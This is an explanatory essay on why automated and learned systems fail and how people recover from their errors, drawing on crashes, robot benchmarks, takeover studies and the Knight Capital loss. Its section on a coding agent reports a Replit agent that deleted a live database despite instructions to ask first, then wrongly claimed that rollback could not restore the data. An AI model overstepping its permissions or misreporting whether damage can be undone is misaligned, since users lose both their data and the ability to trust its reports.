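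A common way to reduce false alarms is to brake only after the system reports an obstacle in three frames in a row. If errors are independent from frame to frame, the expected rate falls to about one false alarm every 28 million hours. But errors often persist, as when a shadow that looks like a pedestrian in one frame will probably look like one in the next. If a mistaken detection has a 90% chance of continuing into each new frame, 81% of these mistakes last at least three frames and trigger the brakes.

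The rule also delays the response to real obstacles by at least 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 3 metres. The delay is longer for objects that are hard to see. If the system has a 50% chance of detecting a pedestrian in dark clothing in each frame, independently of the other frames, it needs an average of 14 frames to get three detections in a row, compared with two frames without the rule. That adds 1.2 seconds on average.

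Developers can reduce false alarms by accepting more missed dangers, or the reverse, but reducing both at once requires better information or better interpretation of it.

### One faulty sensor: the Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes involved conventional software with no machine learning. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, such as approaching a stall, this made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing therefore added a software function called MCAS. It responded to a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

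On 28 October 2018, an engineer replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high because of a calibration error during an earlier repair. The aircraft took off from Jakarta the next morning with 189 people on board.

1. A stall warning started shaking the captain's control column at take-off and continued for most of the flight. The two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes.
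2. When the pilots retracted the flaps, the software pushed the nose down for about ten seconds.
3. The captain used an electric switch to move the tail back. Each use of the switch reset MCAS, which could push again five seconds after he released it, because the sensor reading was still high.
4. The cycle repeated more than 20 times. The captain largely kept up with it, but then he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to undo each push.
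5. The tail moved so far out of position that pulling on the control column could no longer hold the nose up. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing everybody on board.

In a working feedback loop, pushing the nose down lowers the measured angle, which ends the command, but here the sensor error kept the reading high. At one point, the left sensor read 18 degrees nose up while the right one read 3 degrees nose down.

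Sensors of this type seldom fail. Boeing counted 25 stall warnings, most due to faulty sensors, in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours of the 737. It had let MCAS rely on a single sensor because its safety analysis assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter the system if it pushed the nose down by mistake.

An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after its left sensor also began giving false readings and MCAS again relied on that one sensor. Investigators disagree about why the sensor failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. The Ethiopian inquiry pointed out that a runway inspection had found no bird remains or debris. According to FlightGlobal, the NTSB replied that the inspection took place eight days after the crash and missed the area where the false readings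 began.

FAA (2022), the American aviation regulator's summary of the repairs, describes several software changes. MCAS now compares the two sensors and doesn't use their readings if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can push the nose down only once for each high-angle event, and must stop while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose. A warning that the sensors disagree now works on every aircraft. Before the crashes, it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

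With two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but can't tell which reading is right. Comparing the readings would also miss an error common to both sensors, for example if ice jammed the two vanes at similar angles. When the readings disagree, the software can stop using MCAS because the aircraft doesn't need it in normal flight, but a driverless car can't stop detecting the road in the same way.

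### Changing classifications: the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, although all its sensors appeared to be working. The car was a modified Volvo with eight radars, eleven cameras and a roof-mounted lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances to surrounding objects). It was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) at about 10 p.m. when it hit the woman, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software did in the last six seconds before the impact.

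| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
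| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of where she had been. A few consecutive positions would have shown something moving steadily across the road. Instead, the software treated her as a new object each time and predicted that she would stay still or travel along the neighbouring lane.

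The software finally recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was programmed to wait one second before acting. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard, or the operator was supposed to take over. But the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began, and she had been looking down, with her phone streaming a television show. When the delay ended, the software calculated that its maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

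The car had enough time to stop. It was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and it could have stopped in roughly 42 metres without exceeding Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake.

Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might also have prevented the death, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the real result might have been worse.

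Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when the classification changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and to brake hard even when it can't avoid a crash. It also removed the one-second pause and reported no increase in false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash, so the result doesn't show that the pause was unnecessary at the higher speed.

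Machine learning explains only part of the Tempe crash. The unstable classification is typical of a learned system faced with something unusual, here a person partly hidden by a bicycle and crossing where the designers didn't expect anyone. Better training data might have helped. But discarding the object's history, pausing before braking and switching off Volvo's system were design decisions that could have been just as harmful in a car whose classifier followed hand-written rules.

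The mistakes in the 737 MAX's design are relevant to automation in general, not to machine learning in particular. Its designers gave a single input control over a powerful mechanism, let the software repeat its action without limit and relied on people to notice the fault. Replacing the learned parts of a machine with conventional code would not correct any of these mistakes. However, engineers can usually find the faulty rule in conventional code after a failure and change it, as Boeing did. Engineers who retrain a classifier after it misclassifies an unusual pedestrian also have to test whether the new version classifies other unusual pedestrians correctly.

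### Moving a robot's camera

Robot tests measure the effect of unfamiliar conditions more systematically than accidents can. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. The best models now succeed at well over 90% of the tasks, but in scenes very similar to those in their training demonstrations. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models without extra training, changing one thing at a time: the camera position, the arm's starting position, the lighting, the background, the layout of objects, the wording of the instruction or the image quality.

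*DIVA* (2026) lists 10,030 variations in the full test, including 1,599 with a changed camera view and 1,550 with a changed starting position. A model attempts each variation once. With that many attempts, chance alone would shift a success rate by only a percentage point or two.

Two reports from October 2026 tested newer models. In *RoboSeed* (2026), ABot-M0's overall success rate fell from 96.8% in the original scenes to 80.0% in the changed ones. In *ΔWAM* (2026), the model was almost unaffected by a new starting position but did much worse when the camera moved.

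| Model | Original scenes | Changed camera | Changed starting position | Changed lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, with a wrist camera | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, without a wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 68.2% |
| ABot-M0, in *RoboSeed* | 96.8% | 65.7% | 60.8% | 94.9% |
| The model in *ΔWAM* | 98.2% | 60.9% | 96.2% | 86.8% |

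π0, the predecessor of the π0.5 model in the latency tests, still succeeded 79.4% of the time when Fei and colleagues blurred or otherwise degraded its images. It almost always failed when the images were clear but the arm started somewhere new. As with compounding error, the robot is outside the expert's recordings, but here it starts there, before it has made any mistake.

The models seem to have learned where objects usually are more than what they are. Several models handled extra objects on the table but failed much more often when Fei and colleagues moved the target. In another test, the instruction named a different object, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success rates fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task anyway.

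These weaknesses can be reduced. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes movements relative to what the robot observes instead of in fixed room coordinates. Its model succeeded 69.7% of the time with a changed camera and 66.0% with a changed starting position, far above most of the 2025 results. A competing model cited in *ΔWAM* succeeded about 76% of the time with a changed camera. Progress has been quick but uneven, and a robot that fails a quarter of the time when its camera has been moved would be a nuisance in most homes.

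All these results come from simulation, and the researchers chose the size of each change. *RoboSeed* warns that the categories differ in difficulty, so a lower score for camera changes than for lighting doesn't prove that viewpoint is the underlying weakness. Still, the tests show that a model's success rate in familiar scenes can be a very poor predictor of its success rate in unfamiliar ones. π0 and OpenVLA-OFT were three percentage points apart in the original scenes and 44 points apart after the camera moved.

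### Would better sensors make the task easier?

If sensing makes driving hard, better sensors may make it easier. People who argue this often compare Waymo with Tesla. Waymo's cars carry lidar as well as radar and cameras, and have driven passengers for years with nobody at the wheel. Tesla has relied on cameras, and for most of that time its cars have needed a person watching the road. On this view, Waymo's task is easier than a human driver's because its cars measure distances directly, while Tesla's was harder because its older cameras captured less detail than a person sees. Tesla's slow progress would then be weak evidence about what learned systems can do.

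The optics support part of this. Tesla's older cameras had about 1.2 megapixels. If an image is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 50 degrees, a pedestrian half a metre wide at 100 metres is about seven pixels across. Distance is even harder to measure. Two cameras can estimate it from the small difference between their images, but the error grows with the square of the distance. For cameras 30 centimetres apart with a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a half-pixel error in matching the images causes an error of about 3 metres at 50 metres and 11 metres at 100. Lidar is usually accurate to within a few centimetres at either distance. Learned systems can also judge distance from motion and the familiar sizes of objects, so these figures aren't a limit on what cameras can do.

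Supporters of cameras reply that people drive using their eyes, so images must contain enough information. Cameras are also cheap, so a company can put them on far more cars and collect more driving data. Each additional type of sensor can produce readings that conflict with the others, and developers then need a way to decide which to trust.

People can drive by sight, which shows that it is possible but not that current software can do it safely. Any comparison with people also has to account for how well eyes cope with glare and darkness. Comparing Waymo with Tesla gives only weak evidence too, because the companies differ in much more than their sensors. Waymo has restricted its service to mapped areas and has remote staff to advise its cars, while Tesla has sold a system for use almost anywhere. Nobody can tell from their records how much difference lidar makes.

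The two versions of OpenVLA-OFT are a cleaner comparison, although they control a robot arm. Adding a wrist camera raised success from 16.8% to 59.7% when the main camera moved, but with a new starting position, the version with the extra camera did slightly worse. A second view can help because models can still use it when the main one is lost. In another test, Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera completely, and three models with wrist cameras still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time.

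A new sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons from the existing ones. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss one obstacle in a million. If a tenth of each sensor's misses have a common cause, such as thick fog, both miss about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as many. A second camera next to the first would probably share even more of the first camera's failures.

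Developers also have to choose how to combine the sensors' results. If the car brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, it misses fewer obstacles but responds to both sensors' false alarms. Waiting for both to agree makes false alarms rare but causes the car to miss more obstacles. Two sensors still allow a better trade-off between these errors than one, and a developer can vary the rule, for example by making the car slow gently when one sensor detects an obstacle and brake hard when both do.

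In Tempe, radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and lidar 5.2 seconds before, while she became visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before. The extra sensors gave the car more than three additional seconds to respond, but that time was wasted because the software misinterpreted the object they had detected. Waymo's cars also carry lidar, yet some have driven into floods and construction zones, where it is harder to recognise that the car shouldn't drive on a surface than to measure the distance to it.

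## Time to notice an error, stop and undo it

Learned systems will keep making some errors, however good their sensors and training data become. Whether an error does harm depends partly on how long it lasts. A person or another part of the machine must notice the error, decide what to do and act before it causes harm. Folding laundry meets this recovery-time condition far more easily than driving does.

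### Stopping distance and takeover time

Harm usually becomes unavoidable some time before it happens. A car heading for a stationary lorry has missed its deadline once it needs more room to stop than it has left, even if the impact is still two seconds away. If the car travels at speed v, starts braking after t seconds and then slows at a rate a, its stopping distance is:

v·t + v²/(2a)

A driver travelling at 13.4 m/s (30 mph) who reacts in 1 second and brakes firmly, at 7 m/s², covers 13.4 metres before braking and 12.8 metres while braking, or about 26 metres in total. At 29 m/s (65 mph), the total is about 89 metres. The total more than triples when speed slightly more than doubles because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

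These figures are for somebody who is already driving. A person supervising an automated car may have to look up, work out what the traffic is doing and get their hands and feet to the controls. Resuming control like this is called a takeover, and the last column includes an assumed 2 extra seconds for it.

| Speed | Stopping distance with a 1-second reaction | Stopping distance with 2 more seconds for takeover |
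|---|---|---|
| 13.4 m/s (30 mph) | 26 m | 53 m |
| 29 m/s (65 mph) | 89 m | 147 m |

Suppose the lorry is 100 metres away and the car is travelling at 29 m/s. Without braking, the car will hit the lorry in 3.4 seconds, and it must start braking within 1.4 seconds to avoid a collision. The attentive driver stops 11 metres short. The supervisor starts braking after 3 seconds, with only 13 metres left, and hits the lorry at nearly 26 m/s. In town, with an obstacle 50 metres ahead and a speed of 13.4 m/s, the same delay leads to a collision at about 6.5 m/s.

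Steering around the lorry might take less room than stopping. But the next lane has to be clear, and a person who has only just looked up may not know whether it is.

### Why human supervisors miss errors

Chemical plants and airlines relied on people to watch machines and step in long before anyone tested a driverless taxi. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that this arrangement leaves people with work they do badly and gives them little chance to get better at it.

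Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, drew on experiments in which people watched for rare signals. She concluded that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Having operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

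An operator who notices a fault may no longer have the skill to deal with it. People who stop controlling a process by hand lose their feel for how large a correction should be and when to make it. They may then overcorrect, making the process oscillate, and find it hard to tell whether the fault or their own corrections are causing the swings.

Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge mentions operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the current state of the process. In an emergency there is no time for that, and the job is harder than usual because something has already gone wrong.

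Better automation can make this worse because the operator gets less practice. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice if that isn't possible, though nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control.

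In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested part of this argument by having 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

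After about 20 minutes, people working with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its misses than people working with the variable one. But when monitoring was their only task, participants caught the misses very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

That last result suggests Bainbridge's half-hour limit is too sweeping, at least for people with nothing else to do. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the routine had to miss malfunctions often enough for the experimenters to measure detection in half an hour, while a safety driver may wait weeks for a dangerous mistake. Bored supervisors also find other things to do, as the operator in Tempe did with her phone.

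### How long a takeover takes

The 2 seconds in the table was an assumption, but researchers have measured takeovers many times, mostly in driving simulators. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. It defined takeover time as the time from a warning or a hazard to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The mean takeover times from 520 sets of results averaged 2.72 seconds. This includes the driver's reaction time, so the comparable figure in the example above is 3 seconds.

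The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. Several conditions made a consistent difference:

- Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds on average, which is 39 metres at 29 m/s.
- Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment.
- A warning that used sound was 1.41 seconds faster than a purely visual one, although few studies compared the two.
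- In highly urgent situations the average was 2.25 seconds, compared with 3.95 when there was little urgency.

A driver can grab the wheel quickly and still do the wrong thing, so the figures for urgency are less reassuring than they look. One earlier review concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds to take over successfully, and another concluded that 10 seconds is adequate. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) also associates longer time budgets with slower but better takeovers.

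Average takeover times don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers matter most. Martens and Zhang (2020) pointed out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that some drivers take much longer than the mean and that collisions come from these outliers. The meta-analysis also found that conditions with long average times tended to have a wide spread.

Takeovers could go worse on real roads than in the simulators. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and volunteers in a takeover experiment probably expect to take over. In 486 of the 520 sets of results, the car also signalled the driver to take over, but a car gives no such signal when it makes a mistake without detecting it.

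### The Avride crashes

In May 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Avride, a developer of automated cars, some of which carry Uber passengers in Dallas. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with the automated system driving and an operator in the driver's seat. Agency staff watched video of every crash and saw Avride cars change lanes into neighbouring vehicles, fail to slow for traffic ahead and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. The crashes damaged property and allegedly caused one minor injury.

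Jones reported in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (KERA News) that only one of the crash accounts mentioned a safety monitor trying to intervene.

Fifteen of the crash accounts don't mention an intervention, but that doesn't show that none of those operators tried one. An operator may have started braking a moment before impact, and whoever wrote the account may have left that out. Avride sometimes records such attempts. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of a later account that is not among the 16, describes a safety driver who tried to avoid the conflict and couldn't. This makes the lack of any mention in the 15 accounts slightly stronger evidence that the operators didn't intervene.

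In some of the crashes, the operator may have been able to do little. Platform Aeronaut also has a copy of one of the 16 accounts, in which an SUV entered a junction without stopping properly and hit the rear left of an Avride car. Carrier Management (2026) quotes the company's reply that most of its cars were moving slowly and that other road users triggered many of the events. The reply is only a partial defence, because the operator of a slow car also has more room to stop.

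Crash reports also leave out every intervention that worked. The public would see 16 reports whether operators faced 1,000 dangerous manoeuvres and prevented 984 crashes, or faced 20 and prevented four. Avride reviewed its records of disengagements and near misses after NHTSA asked for more information, but its later recall report included no counts from them.

That recall report is better evidence of whether the operators could have intervened in time than the missing sentences are. In August 2026 Avride recalled the software on 223 test vehicles. Avride stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that the software could steer a car towards a vehicle in the next lane with high confidence and little warning, leaving the operator with "inadequate time to intervene effectively". By Avride's own account, the recovery-time condition failed.

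Avride's main remedy was to restrict sideways manoeuvres and block lane changes when the software identifies a possible conflict. It also added a collision warning for the operator, but this is likely to help less because a car moving sideways at 1 metre per second closes a 1-metre gap in 1 second, well under half the average takeover time.

### Machines that can simply stop

Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap. The machine then needs only to detect that something is wrong, and people can look for the cause afterwards. This works when the machine has a safe state, a condition it can enter at any moment without causing harm. If a lift's controller loses track of the cabin's position, brakes can hold the cabin where it is. The passengers may have to wait, but they are safe. A robot arm behind a fence can stop mid-movement.

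False alarms are also easier to accept when a system can reach a safe state with little disruption. If a needless stop delays a factory by ten seconds, engineers can make the arm stop at the slightest doubt and miss very few real dangers. A car in traffic can't be allowed to stop needlessly that often.

Stopping a machine or cutting its power doesn't always make it safe. A robot arm that has trapped a worker's hand against a table has to release it, and an arm without brakes may drop a heavy part when its power fails. Engineers have to choose a safe state for each task and check that the machine can reach it from any position.

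An aircraft in flight has no safe state it can enter immediately. A person or an automated system has to control it until it lands.

For processes like this, Bainbridge's advice depended on how much time the operator has. People can take over if the process will tolerate several minutes of neglect while they work out what is happening. With less time, responses they have practised until they need no thought may keep the situation under control while they think. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, the process should not be built.

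A car's safe state depends on its operating domain. In a car park it can stop almost anywhere. If it stops in the middle lane of a motorway, it becomes an obstacle, and reaching the hard shoulder means driving for perhaps another half a minute with the sensors and software that have just failed. The same car may therefore meet the recovery-time condition on a slow private road but not on a motorway.

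### Tight coupling and interactive complexity

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984), which gave a more general account of systems that people can't rescue in time. He called a system tightly coupled if its steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so trouble in one part reaches the next before anybody can interrupt it. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't readily see.

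A system can have one property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can pause the flow of water, but its parts interact in fairly obvious ways. A university is complex because its departments affect each other in unexpected ways, but it is loosely coupled because fixing most bad decisions can wait until next term. Perrow put nuclear plants among the systems with both properties, and argued that serious accidents in such systems are bound to happen eventually, even if they are rare.

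Tight coupling shortens the time to harm, and interactive complexity lengthens the time people need to notice and understand a problem. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, because it showed the command sent to the valve and not the valve's actual position. The operators took more than two hours to shut off the leak.

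Perrow also thought that such systems place conflicting demands on their staff. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires quick responses that everybody has rehearsed. Another safety device may not help, since it is one more part that can interact with the others.

His critics object that he offered no good way to measure either property, so people may be tempted to call a system complex after it has failed. Other researchers have studied organisations such as aircraft carriers, whose crews run fast, complicated operations with few serious accidents, and credit this to training and redundancy. The framework is probably more useful for finding weak points in a system than for predicting how often it will fail.

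### Knight Capital, 2012

Software without sensors or moving parts can be tightly coupled too. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of an error in conventional software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published the details in a 2013 order.

Knight had written new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was starting that day. The code had to go on eight servers, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a flag (a marker attached to an order) that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. When orders with the flag reached the server the technician had missed, they activated Power Peg.

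Power Peg should have stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares to complete the customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted those shares, so the function kept sending orders. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Starting about an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails that mentioned the Power Peg error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the firm lost about $10 million a minute while its staff looked for the cause. To try to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse, because those servers then began running Power Peg too.

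The inputs were clean and the computers followed their instructions exactly. An exchange completes a trade in a fraction of a second, and the new owner of the shares may not want to give them back. In this case, the exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. The cause would also have been hard for anybody to work out in a few minutes, because it was a combination of abandoned code, a reused flag and one missed server.

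### A coding agent and a live database

AI agents that write software can now make this sort of change themselves. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, an online programming company. He had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission, but it deleted the contents of a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

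Lemkin published screenshots during the incident, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and apologised. It is less clear why the agent issued the command. The agent later generated an explanation that it had "panicked", but a language model's after-the-fact explanation is poor evidence of what caused its earlier output.

According to the agent's messages, Replit's rollback feature could not restore the data. Lemkin tried it anyway and recovered the data, but he could easily have believed the messages and given up. An agent that has just made a serious error is not a good source on whether the error can be undone.

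Lemkin's instruction to ask first was only text in a conversation. Nothing in the database enforced it, so the deletion took effect as soon as the agent issued the command, before he could object. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code.

### Backups, staged release and limited permissions

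Reversibility is how fully and how easily somebody can undo an action's effects. It changes the deadline in the recovery-time condition. Without a backup, somebody has to stop a mistaken deletion before the command runs, but a backup extends the deadline until the last good copy disappears, which may be weeks later.

A backup helps only if the error can't reach it. An agent with permission to delete both the database and its backups can destroy them all. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and a program has been corrupting addresses unnoticed for 45, every remaining backup contains some of the damage. Restoring a backup also discards good work done since it was made, and it can't recall an email or a payment already sent.

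Staged release means giving a change to a small share of users or machines before the rest. An error still takes effect just as quickly, but it can do less damage before somebody notices. The first stage has to be large enough to reveal the problem. If a fault appears once in 1,000 uses, a trial of 500 uses has a 39% chance of revealing it, and a trial of 3,000 uses has a 95% chance.

Knight installed its code in stages over several days. But the flag that activated the fault came into use everywhere on the same morning, so the earlier stages hadn't tested the new behaviour. A stage is useful only if the new behaviour is put to real use and somebody checks the results before the next stage begins.

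Limited permissions reduce the harm an error can do even if nobody notices it. A coding agent that can read a live database but not write to it can't delete the records, whatever code it generates. A trading program can have a limit on the total value of the shares it holds. The SEC criticised Knight for lacking automatic controls of this kind, which could have stopped the orders before anybody worked out what Power Peg was doing. These limits also restrict useful work, so somebody fixing an urgent problem will be tempted to grant the agent full access and may then forget to withdraw it.

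### Approval requests and attention

An approval step delays an action until a person approves it, so a reviewer can take an hour over a message to a customer. This is a big advantage over supervising a car, where nobody can approve each movement of the steering wheel.

Too many approval requests, however, recreate the monitoring problem. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 would cause serious harm. The reviewer sees a harmful request about once every five working days and approves nearly a thousand harmless ones in between. Reviewers can then start to click "approve" the way the operators filled in their log, without taking in what is on the screen. Parasuraman and colleagues' results suggest that this inattention will be worse for reviewers who have other work to do at the same time, as most will.

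If the harmful requests all involve deletions, payments or messages to outsiders, the agent could ask for approval only for those actions. With five such requests a day, one in 25 would be harmful, and the reviewer would have good reason to read each one. The request also has to describe the action's effect. "Delete 1,200 records from the live database" gives a reviewer a much better chance of noticing an error than "run the cleanup script".

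Some evidence suggests that people want approval steps placed this way. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students completed five tasks with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The researchers chose tasks that differed in privacy, stakes and reversibility. After each task, the students rated the agent on several scales from 1 to 5.

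| Task | How successful it was | Trust in the agent | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which files to submit for an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

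All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without a preview or a request for confirmation, including one who had told it to send the message once written. High stakes alone did not make students want to be asked first. They were least keen on approval for the assignment check, which the researchers rated as the task with the highest stakes.

Pochampally and colleagues labelled both the email and the assignment check irreversible, but in the assignment check the agent only identified the files. The student could still look at them before submitting anything, whereas the agent had already sent the email. The email also went to another person and involved a different kind of action, so the researchers say they can't tell how much of the difference came from irreversibility. The students also thought the agent did worst on the email, which could account for some of the lost trust.

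The study measured what students wanted, so it can't show whether they would have caught a bad email. It suggests that they would tolerate few interruptions for searches and plans but would welcome one before a message is sent. The researchers propose letting users set permissions for each type of action, but warn that people who face too many settings may allow everything.

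## Working among people

A robot's own movements affect what the people around it do, and so change what it has to predict. A person walking towards the robot may slow down, step aside or stop to see what it does, whereas a rolling ball follows the same path whether or not a robot is nearby. Recordings of people reacting to something else can therefore teach the robot only part of how people will react to it.

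People also communicate informally, such as by taking half a step off the kerb or slightly changing pace. Some have authority over the machine. A firefighter can close a street by raising a hand, and a driverless car that continues because the light is green will get in the way. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) describes dozens of complaints from San Francisco's emergency responders about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting emergency scenes. In 2023 a taxi run by Cruise entered a junction on green and failed to yield to a crossing fire truck. Cruise's remote staff stepped in only when a car requested help, so they were little use when the software hadn't detected a problem. Waymo's cars have also had trouble with stopped school buses and police traffic breaks.

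People also test machines. *Walking with Robots* (2026) cites early observations of public robots in which children discovered they could play with a robot's sensors. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024) reviews field studies in which people photographed driverless vehicles, tested them and, in one study, deliberately blocked their way. More often, bystanders help a robot by clearing space for it and adapting to its movement. This help can make a trial look more successful than it was, because people did some of the robot's work.

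### One encounter at a crossing

Suppose a pedestrian reaches the kerb at a place with no signals or markings. An automated car is 50 metres away and travelling at 13.4 m/s (30 mph), so it will reach her in 3.7 seconds. At a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, she needs 2.5 seconds to cross a 3.5-metre lane. *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* (Hulse, 2022) reviews studies of ordinary traffic in which pedestrians rarely accepted gaps shorter than 2 seconds and more often took gaps of at least 3. With a gap of 3.7 seconds, she may well cross in front of the car.

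The car's software has to predict whether she will. If it starts braking after half a second, it can brake gently, at 2 m/s², and stop before it reaches her path. If it waits another second for a clearer sign, it has to brake at 3 m/s². If it waits two more seconds, it has to brake at more than 5 m/s², which is uncomfortably close to an emergency stop.

Suppose the car brakes gently after the first half-second. The pedestrian still can't be sure whether it is yielding or merely approaching with caution, an ambiguity that *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) points out. She steps off the kerb and stops to check, as 41% of crossing pedestrians did in one study in Hulse's review. The software now detects somebody standing still, predicts that she will wait and releases the brakes. But she has seen the car slow almost to a halt, so she starts walking again, and then the car brakes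 and she stops.

Each responds to what the other was doing a moment earlier, like the delayed controller that kept overshooting its target. *Walking with Robots* describes similar stand-offs between self-driving cars and other drivers, in which the car seems to wait and then moves off just as the other driver does.

Two people might settle this stand-off with a wave, though such gestures are uncommon. Hulse cites two studies in which only 3% to 4% of pedestrians gestured, spoke or tried to make eye contact with a driver, although in a third, at a railway station car park, pedestrians used hand gestures in 17% of encounters. Pedestrians and drivers communicate mostly through movement, so the car could end the stand-off by stopping well short of the pedestrian and staying there until she has crossed.

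### Why the most efficient movement may not be the clearest

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two easily confused properties of a robot's movement. A movement is predictable if it matches what an onlooker who already knows the goal would expect. It is more legible the sooner an onlooker who doesn't know the goal can infer it from the first part of the movement.

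Their model assumes that onlookers expect efficient movement. Each path has a cost C, such as its length, and the most predictable path to a goal is the cheapest one. For legibility, the onlooker has watched the hand go from its start S to a point Q and compares the possible goals G:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−[C(path so far) + C*(Q, G) − C*(S, G)])

C* is the lowest cost of any path between two points, and P(G) on the right is how likely goal G seemed beforehand. The part in square brackets is the detour the hand would have made if G were its goal. A larger detour makes that goal less likely.

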